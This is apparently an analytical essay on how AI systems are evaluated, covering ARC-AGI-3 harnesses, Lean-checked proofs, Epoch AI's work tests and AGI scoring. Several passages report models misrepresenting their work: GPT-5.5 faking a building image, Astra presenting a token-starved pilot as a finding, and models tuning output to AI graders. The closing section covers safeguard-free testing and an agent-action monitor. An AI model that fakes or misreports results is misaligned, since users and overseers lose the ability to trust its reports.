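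The foundation keeps sandboxes out of its official tests because of an early experiment with researchers at Duke University. The experiment used a harness that let a model search and process its record of the game with Python. In one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, which the researchers hadn't seen, the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of particular games.

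It also concluded that models had no trouble seeing the board, since the same model could play well through the same interface. That doesn't follow, because a Python program can find the shapes in a grid for a model that can't see them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, mainly determines scores on these games.

### Astra's notation and programs

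Rumelhart and colleagues argued in 1986 that people reason with the help of external symbols, but they worried that their account didn't explain who invents the symbols. Astra's notes are some evidence on this point, because nobody had given it a notation for the games it played. In a game with coloured arms that the player can lengthen, shorten and turn, it gave each arm a number and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another line listed the cell to click for each operation. In a different game it recorded the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

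This is a modest invention. Astra took equals signs, coordinates and command-like words from mathematics and programming and adapted them to a new situation. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that most new representations arise in much this way, through small changes to older ones. But some advances in notation have been greater. Writing numbers with a zero, for example, made whole classes of calculation easier, while Astra's shorthand mostly records what it had already worked out.

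One could test how much the shorthand helps by translating the notes into plain English with the same information and letting another copy of the model continue from them. If it played equally well, the shorthand would be only a convenience. A harder test would use games that coordinates describe poorly, such as those where only the connections between shapes matter, and see whether the model comes up with a better description.

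ARC Prize also gave Astra a sandbox, using a research harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program that found routes, then added one for combat and another for guards on patrol. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen. This is close to Chollet's proposal, in which intuition suggests a program and running it shows whether it is right. It also fits the definition of deliberate reasoning well, since Astra kept an explicit model of the game, tested it and extended it when the game turned out to be more complicated.

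These games are now too easy to show how much the programs added, because Astra already scored nearly 100% without them.

### A small model that plays through Python

Code can help weaker models more. In the summer of 2026, Tufa Labs' system, The Duck, won first place in ARC Prize's mid-contest milestone prize. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run on the contest's hardware. The Duck's harness turns the game state into Python variables, and the model writes a few lines of code, runs them, makes a move and looks at the result. When the conversation gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

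Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised its own. Chollet would hope for this result, because an improvised tool is evidence of the model's own skill. It also fits Sutton's warning against building human knowledge into AI. Tufa Labs credited its progress mainly to better models and to showing the model pictures of the board as well as the raw grid.

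Having the model write code helped the winner, but the two runners-up did fairly well without it. Both used another small open model, Gemma-4-31B, which chose the next move or moves from pictures of the board. The third-placed system had its best run with nearly all of its author's extra machinery switched off.

Tufa Labs went on to win the whole ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%, and Chen's team finished 1.4 points behind. These scores shouldn't be compared with Claude Fable's 81.2%, because the contest uses different private games and limits each system to one graphics chip for nine hours. The contestants also designed their systems for this kind of game, so under Chollet's definition part of the systems' skill belongs to the designers.

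### What the games leave out

When GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. It had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet had also given an end point in December 2024, when he said that AGI will have arrived once nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's refusal is therefore not simply a case of moving the goalposts, even though *ARC-AGI-3* openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. The foundation has also stood by Chollet's view, reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress.

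Two features of the games are good reasons for caution, regardless of Chollet's criterion. First, the games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and one careful experiment is enough to establish a rule. Outside a game, a treatment may work for one patient and fail for the next, and someone has to decide how many cases are enough to draw a conclusion. Second, although Astra had to discover the goal, which Blocksworld doesn't require, a designer had put a goal there to find, and there was a clear signal when the player reached it and completed the level.

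Each game is also short. Most successful human players needed under about ten minutes, and neither they nor the models were tested a month later on what they had learned. A model could therefore score 99.9% on the games and still get a zero for long-term memory storage, which is the score Hendrycks and colleagues gave an earlier OpenAI model.

Measuring efficiency is also a problem, because the foundation counts only moves and not cost. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 for each game they tried. The price of computing will fall, so this difference may not last. The score also leaves out everything a model experienced before the game began, which is a bigger problem for Chollet's original argument. The human players also had decades of experience, but developers can choose what a model practises on. If a future model had trained on a million invented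 games, its low number of moves in the next one would partly reflect skill gained from that training.

Memorization is still a much less plausible explanation for these results than for a correct Towers of Hanoi program. The private games are new, the models had no instructions, and the best score rose from below 1% to 100% in less than a year. Anyone who thinks repeated pattern completion can't work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar closed world will have to argue that training on similar games explains most of the improvement.

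The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. Such a test will be harder to mark than a game, where a level is either finished or not, because someone has to judge whether a new idea is any good.

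## How to judge open-ended research and professional work

A new idea in mathematics is easier to judge than most other work, because if it leads to a proof, software such as Lean can check every step. No such checker exists for an architect's drawings or a research plan. In the autumn of 2026, language models with tools helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but the best of them still couldn't do the everyday work of one research organisation to that organisation's standard. Whether or not someone thinks pattern completion with tools is enough for general intelligence, they have to explain the result that counts against their view.

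### How a proof checker turns guesses into certain results

Lean checks proofs written by a person or a model. The writer states a theorem in Lean's language and gives an argument for it, and Lean either accepts the argument or reports a step that doesn't follow. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It writes the numbers as 2k + 1 and 2m + 1 and claims that their sum is 2(k + m). Lean rejects this and returns the equation it couldn't verify. The model uses the message to find that it dropped the two ones, and changes the sum to 2(k + m + 1), which Lean accepts.

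For a longer theorem, the model can outline the proof as a set of smaller claims, or lemmas. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. The model then works on the lemmas one at a time, using Lean's error messages to repair its proofs. If attempts to prove a lemma keep failing, the lemma may be false, and the model has to change the outline. Once Lean accepts a lemma's proof, other agents can use the lemma without rereading the proof.

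Checking each step greatly improves the odds of completing a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 lemmas and each attempt at a lemma is right half the time. A model that wrote out the whole proof without any checks would get it right about once in 10³⁰¹ tries. If Lean checks each lemma and the model retries the failures, the model needs two attempts per lemma on average, or about 2,000 in total.

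A fairly good checker would not be enough for a hard problem. If only one attempt in a million is right, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts will let through about 10,000 bad proofs for every good one. Lean lets through practically none, so a system that uses it can make wild guesses and rely on Lean to reject the bad ones.

Lean doesn't help choose the outline, though. It accepts any correctly proved lemma, whether or not the lemma helps prove the theorem. It also doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. If the model had written "two even numbers add up to an even number" at the top of the file and proved that instead, the file would have passed.

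### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, started from an older idea. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics in 1969. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts.

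It isn't clear whether Alpöge or Claude thought of the chain. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), which draws on the same four-page note by Alpöge, says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them came from a machine-written summary, so even he can't fully describe the division of labour.

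Alpöge's contribution was still considerable. He had been planning for this problem since his student days, and he chose the approach. Some indirect evidence suggests that this mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, although it produced a new result about the same function. The November proof took about six weeks, according to a timeline Claude compiled. But the model may have improved between August and November, so we can't credit the whole difference to Alpöge's steering.

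Lean checked every step, but it couldn't confirm that the theorem at the top of the file was really the Riemann hypothesis. The release contained about 175,000 source files, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that experts also had to rule out hidden assumptions. They did this within a day. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and separate programs then rechecked the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

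None of this required anyone to understand the argument. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, welcomed the proof but called its origin in AI "slightly unsatisfying", and pointed out that nobody yet fully understood it. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. A checker makes this shortening safe because each new version either passes or fails. But the original also passed, at more than 200 times the length, so passing doesn't show that a proof is elegant or insightful.

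The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the proof, hasn't decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The system that proved the theorem was a mathematician working with a model and a checker. Its success shows that the model can contribute at the highest level, but not that the model and checker would have proved the theorem without the mathematician.

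Formal proof can also involve no new mathematics. Anthropic has used AI to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and describes the verification as the only novelty. This is hard work that takes a great deal of repair, but people had already supplied the ideas.

### Navier–Stokes and the source of the method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that equals about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

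The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the agents proposed the argument and OpenAI formalized the whole result in Lean, a proof assistant. Using so many agents makes sense when a checker can discard their mistakes. A human referee would need years to find the good attempt among 10,000, and might well accept a bad one first.

People had chosen the problem and stated it exactly, and they may also have supplied the method. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted progress he had made with Alpöge on closely related problems, building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work while it was still unpublished. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster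 also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

The dispute is about more than etiquette, because it affects how strongly the proof suggests that the agents can do research. If they began with a promising method that people had developed, they carried out a vast search using it. Finding the method themselves as well would be much better evidence of research ability. The finished proof would look the same in either case, and checking it in Lean can't show where the method came from. A complete record of the agents' prompts and early attempts would be more informative.

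### When people do the checking

The evidence about ideas is clearer for a problem in computer science. Given a map of towns and the cost of building each possible road, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method that always finds it in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible roads, without random choices. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one.

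Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", meaning GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The team verified, simplified and clarified the algorithm. Only they know exactly how the work went, but their account is believable because researchers rarely give away credit for solving a famous problem.

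The three experts were slower than Lean and more likely to miss an error, but they checked the model's work just as Lean does. So a model can supply the central idea of an important result, and people can do the checking. Afterwards, the experts had to decide whether the explanation was clear and which details a reader could do without, and no rule settles those questions. Most professional work consists largely of such decisions.

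### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tried to hand its staff's work to models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to gather the background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch grades the results by hand, using a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

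In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is a lower bar than Epoch's employee standard.

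A model can meet 82% of a rubric's requirements on average and almost never complete a task properly, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of requirements, as it does with the number of steps in a calculation. If a task had 20 independent requirements, the model would meet all of them only about 2% of the time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar gap on another test, in which models had to sort through thousands of messy files to produce a piece of office work. The top model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

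The missing points can matter more to an employer than the rubric implies, because someone has to find the mistakes before fixing them. Hong and colleagues add that the models may be earning the easier points. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. Some of this may reflect Epoch's own taste, since another organisation might have liked a busier graphic.

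The faults in research are harder to attribute to differences in taste. In November the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The last fault can be serious. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Every number may have been correct, in which case a code interpreter would not have caught the mistake.

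A system with an exact checker needs only one of its attempts to succeed, so the relevant measure is something like pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k perhaps in the thousands. Epoch's staff get one report, so its quality depends on how well the model usually performs. Lin and Xu's experiment showed that a large gap between pass@k and usual performance is normal even within mathematics. Equally capable models could therefore have produced the famous proofs and the mediocre reports.

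### Why another model can't easily do the checking

The obvious remedy is to have the model write many reports and another model choose the best. The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, shows the difficulty. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges found Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, and GPT-5.5's on 6.3%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared.

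The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the researchers tried AI judges, the judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. Even if they recognised every good piece of work, nearly two thirds of what they accepted was bad. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it from several sides, which today's agents do badly.

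Epoch's November test also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is worse than having no preference. If a model can't tell which of two reports is better, having it write ten more will not help much, because it may pick the wrong one.

Sometimes an older program can serve as a partial check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes how researchers and coding agents rebuilt a tool that finds where pieces of genetic code belong in a genome. On 10,000 test sequences from yeast, the new program agreed with the old one more than 99.8% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that the agents copied the old program's behaviour, but the comparison would not reveal a scientific mistake that both programs share. Across eight such projects, the agents couldn't reliably judge whether the science was right.

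Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic grading distorts most measurements of progress, because tests that use it favour clear-cut tasks and so make models look better at messy work than they are. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support this. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents improved quickly, but they remain far less capable at this work than the mathematical results suggest.

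The same figures show that checking can't be the whole explanation. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though one can test such code. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Staff credited people with most of the core ideas behind the company's latest models, although one specialist in the early stages of training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

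### Deliberation, training or missing feedback

The faults that Epoch found have at least three plausible explanations, with different predictions. If the models are weak at deliberation, as the control argument suggests, they should keep making mistakes even when someone points out a problem, because they can't turn criticism into a better plan. If they simply lack feedback, good criticism during the work should fix most of the faults. If the cause is training that rewards whatever an automatic grader can score, the faults should shrink as developers train on more realistic work, and they should vary a lot between developers.

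*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a study of "shadow evaluations" that tests the first two predictions. Researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent, with six days to answer it. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

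The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of one and two out of six. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but dropped them after quick trials on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

The agents got feedback from AI tools that reviewed their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. We would expect this from weak deliberation, since they knew about the problems and kept the plan. However, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, so their feedback was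 also less reliable than an expert's. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are too few to support a general conclusion.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a separate test with a numerical target, in which Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, apparently by adapting existing techniques, and Fable achieved none.

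Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance variation make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even when the method does nothing. Lean, however, rejects an invalid proof even if it comes after ten thousand failed attempts. A noisy score is therefore a much worse guide than Lean, and a model that searches hard for a high score may find one that is due to chance.

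Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data, including GPT-6 Astra, also fell short of its full improvement, so a lack of ideas can't have been their only problem. They also had to carry out a long project, interpret disappointing experiments and decide whether to persist. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method, which would have worked, but abandoned it after several bad results.

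Models may not learn even from clear, repeated feedback. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on a test in which models played the complicated board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. Astra's later success at ARC-AGI-3 came from learning within a single short game, but learning from one whole attempt to the next is closer to what a researcher does after a failed project.

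Feedback can remove errors from research without making its questions more interesting. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents each produced a study on a broad theme that people had chosen. Running the agents' code and data exposed flaws that reviewers had missed when they had only the text. In a blind comparison, the agents' studies were more rigorous than recent papers by people, but only 20% introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

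The best evidence for the training explanation is how quickly and unevenly the scores change. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Claude Fable gained 17 points between October and November, while Astra stayed at 65%. All these systems are language models with tools, so a limit of that design can't explain the difference. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi suspects that Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, but it fits Epoch's ranking.

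Other tests rank the models differently. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. Fable's score excludes nine of the 122 tasks because the system had switched to a fallback model on those. Still, we would expect rankings to change between tests if each developer's training suits some kinds of professional work better than others.

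Missing feedback on its own seems the weakest of the three explanations, because the agents often had useful criticism or a score and used it badly. Weak deliberation better describes what went wrong, but it is compatible with the training explanation. Models may deliberate badly because developers have mostly rewarded them on problems with clear answers. If so, better training could fix the problem without any change to pattern completion.

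An experimenter could test this with flawed projects such as Astra's pilot experiment. One copy of the model would get its report back with no comment, a second with an expert's remark that the main finding was wrong, and a third with instructions to raise the token limit. If the second copy finds the faulty setting and redoes the work, the model mainly lacked feedback. If the second copy only adds a caveat while the third fixes the problem, the model is weak at deliberation. The experimenter could then train the model on expert-reviewed projects in other fields and repeat the test. If the model found such faults in a field it hadn't practised, its earlier failure would have been due to a gap in its training. Improvement only in the practised fields would suggest that it had learned what those reviewers liked.

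## How to decide which system a score describes

When a news report says that a model scored 90% on a test, the 90% usually belongs to more than the model. A harness gave the model its instructions and its memory, it may have had a code interpreter or a search engine, and somebody decided how long it could work. The same model can therefore look generally intelligent in one report and badly limited in another. An evaluator can prevent most of this confusion by making five decisions in order:

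1. Draw the boundary of the system by listing every part that counts as the test-taker.
2. Fix the tools and the budget.
3. Choose the people to compare it with, and give them matching conditions.
4. Change only one part at a time.
5. Report the result under every condition.

### Boundary, budget and report

Which parts to count as the system depends on the purpose of the test. A company buying an agent should test the whole product, because that is what its staff will use. A researcher who wants to know what repeated passes through the model can do should keep the chain of thought and leave out the interpreter. Either choice is fine if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to credit successes to the model and blame failures on the harness.

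Standing instructions are part of the system too. On the FrontierCode programming test, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to follow the project's conventions and avoid creating unnecessary test files. These instructions resembled the ones in OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it did not tune them for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the longer version of the test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9%, a difference so small that it could easily come from the instructions.

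The budget includes attempts, time and money as well as tokens. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would give a gap of 43 points, instead of about 31 when both get four attempts. OpenAI's launch table also gives the best score at any effort setting. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but a customer who uses the default setting may get worse results.

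Equal budgets can still favour one harness. On the ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra solved with both official harnesses, ARC Prize found that the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning used 49% fewer tokens. Under a tight token limit, the other harness would run out first, and the scores would mix the effect of losing the reasoning with the effect of the limit. Testing at two or three limits would separate the two effects.

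OpenAI's launch table shows why a comparison should change only one part of a system at a time. It lists 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% for Sol, but OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, and Sol's score seems to come from the standard one. A commenter, intenex, quotes OpenAI as estimating that Sol would get about 30% with Astra's harness. If so, the new model adds about 70 points with that harness but only 55 with the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement can't be divided neatly between model and harness because the better model gains more from the better harness, so printing all four scores is more informative than printing any two.

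A useful report could fit on one line, such as "version 2 at high effort, with Python but no search, notes kept between sessions, one attempt, at most 200,000 tokens: 71%". It should also give the score without Python, even if that score is low.

### Four scores and four verdicts

The choice of human comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from a score. In an invented example, a model and a group of trained analysts solve 100 business-planning problems without tools and another 100, equally hard, with a code interpreter.

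| Invented scores | No tools | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 55 | 88 |
| Analysts, on average | 40 | 92 |

Without tools, the model outscores the analysts 55 to 40. When both have the interpreter, the analysts outscore the model 92 to 88. An advertiser could compare the model's score with the interpreter to the analysts' score without it, and a sceptic could do the reverse. All four scores are correct, but these last two comparisons mostly measure the effect of the interpreter.

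An employer should compare the scores with tools, 88 and 92, because analysts have computers at work. This comparison also seems more relevant to general intelligence, since people don't consider an engineer less intelligent for using a calculator. The scores without tools are still useful because they might show, for instance, that the model's advantage comes from quick arithmetic, which anyone can do with the interpreter.

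Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. Even a carefully chosen human standard can be higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition uses a well-educated adult as the standard, but a score of 100% means mastery of every domain they test, and an ordinary graduate might well score less.

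People and an AI system can have comparable tools without having the same ones. ARC Prize says the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad. Astra could keep notes, which partly replaced a memory that people have anyway but also stored exact coordinates, which few people could keep in their heads. A stricter comparison would include some players with paper, to test whether they needed fewer moves.

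The people also need practice with the tool. An analyst who has never written a program gets little from a code interpreter, while a model has been trained on an enormous amount of code. Testers could recruit people who already program, which would compare skill with one tool. They could also let each person use their usual tool for the work, which is closer to what an employer wants to know.

### Replacing the usual tool

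A model may use Python well because it has good judgement about tools or because its training data included so much Python. To find out which, a tester could replace Python with a small programming language invented for the test, and give the model and the analysts the same short manual and the same number of practice problems. If the language had no loops, so that a program had to repeat a step by calling itself, they would have to plan differently. Renaming Python's commands would be too easy.

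If n is the score with no tool, f the score with the familiar tool and u the score with the unfamiliar one, then the share of the tool's benefit that survives the change is

(u − n) / (f − n).

Suppose the model in the invented example scores 60 with the new language and the analysts score 80. The model keeps 5 of the 33 points it had gained (about 15%), while the analysts keep 40 of their 52 (about 77%). That would suggest that the model's skill depended heavily on familiarity. If the model instead kept most of its gain, the claim that models can't direct their own use of tools would be much harder to defend.

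The new language must be able to do the same work as Python, or the test will measure the language's weaknesses. Testers can check this by having an expert solve all the problems with it. They should also allow enough tokens for reading the manual. Repeating the test a week later, without more practice, would show whether either side had learned the language or had only managed to use it during the first test.

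### Tools that hide a missing ability

In their October 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the combined system's performance can be misleading. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system's strengths make up for something it lacks. These workarounds can make a system look general until it is given a task where they fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is long-term memory. They would test whether an assistant can recall yesterday's grocery list or format a balance sheet in the style agreed earlier in the week. Developers often make up for missing long-term memory by putting everything relevant into a long context window. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task builds up days or weeks of material. For example, if an agent's work produced 100,000 tokens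 a day, it would fill a million-token window in ten days.

Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is search. A model that invents facts can look them up instead, which improves its answers but not its own recall. They think search also hides a more serious gap, because the model lacks a memory that grows with experience and a database of documents can't replace one.

Defenders of the combined system reply that people also work with paper and instruments, and that users never use the model without its tools. By the parity principle, a notebook that did the job of memory would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues can't reject this just because a notebook is an addition, since the remedy they suggest is also an addition, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights to take in new experience. The dispute is about whether the addition does everything that memory does.

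As a practical rule, a tool hides a missing ability if the system still fails on tasks that someone with the ability could do. A context window hides a lack of memory, for example, if the agent can't recall a customer's instructions a month later. A code interpreter is an adequate substitute for arithmetic ability because it can multiply any numbers the model is likely to need.

Newer harnesses make the memory case less clear. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, keeps notes when Astra's context window fills and lets the model search earlier windows. That could well be enough to recover a grocery list, but it is less likely to give the model a skill, because reading an account of fifty chess games is not the same as having improved by playing them. A tester could give an agent ten similar projects over several weeks and see whether the tenth goes better than the first.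 The models that played Earthborne Rangers repeatedly for Epoch AI showed little improvement.

### The 2025 scores and their critics

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, weighting their ten domains equally in both totals. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that this treats all abilities as equally important. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds proposes alternative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people.

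| Domain | GPT-4, out of 10 | GPT-5, out of 10 | Reynolds' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
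| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100% |

These weights make the problem worse. They count long-term storage for 7% instead of 10%, and would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds calls them illustrative and open to revision, but they show that weights taken from human test results won't necessarily penalise a machine for its worst gap. People's memories rarely fail completely, so human data are little help in judging how much a complete failure matters.

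*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) changes the method of averaging instead. An ordinary average lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, falls to zero if any score is zero. Fourati averages the results over a range of averaging methods, from lenient to very strict, and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. By this measure, a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get about 38%, compared with 90% on an ordinary average.

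That better reflects how badly a lack of memory would limit a worker, but the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so the strict methods give usable results. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with the number Fourati chose, but would be about 39% if the zero were replaced with 1%. Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but those puzzles don't test long-term memory, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

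Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system scoring 90% with no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and that evaluators should report all ten scores as well as the total. Reporting the ten scores seems better than arguing over the right average, because readers can then see that the system scored zero on long-term storage.

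Reynolds' objection to one-off testing is stronger. Reynolds would teach a system something, close the session, and test it after a delay without its earlier context or outside retrieval. This would expose a model that only appeared to have learned. But if the system's memory consists of notes, testing it without them is like testing a person after removing part of their brain. It would be fairer to run the delayed test twice, with and without the system's own notes, and to forbid the tester from adding any help in between.

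The 57% score describes GPT-5 in its automatic mode in 2025. The project's official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores. Those scores are poor evidence about today's models, particularly for reasoning and vision.

### What safety tests should include

For safety, the performance of the model and its tools together matters most. An attacker will give a model the best tools available, so a test without them can miss a danger. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly all of Koplow and colleagues' longest formula problems until it had an interpreter. If the task had been to build a weapon, the test without tools would have made the model look safer than it was.

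Testers should also remove the developer's safeguards when they want to know what a model can do, because a determined user may get around them. OpenAI did this for Astra's hacking tests. Astra turned known software flaws into working attacks on every task in one benchmark, but scored only 42.4% on another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Sol before its release. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding harness and what it called a "railfree" version of the model. Outside testers need this help because they could otherwise conclude that a model is safe when they had only set it up badly.

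A test with safeguards removed doesn't show how often the finished product will cause harm, which has to be measured separately. OpenAI ran Sol and Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review, an additional check on the agent's actions. Lower scores are better.

| System | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
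| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

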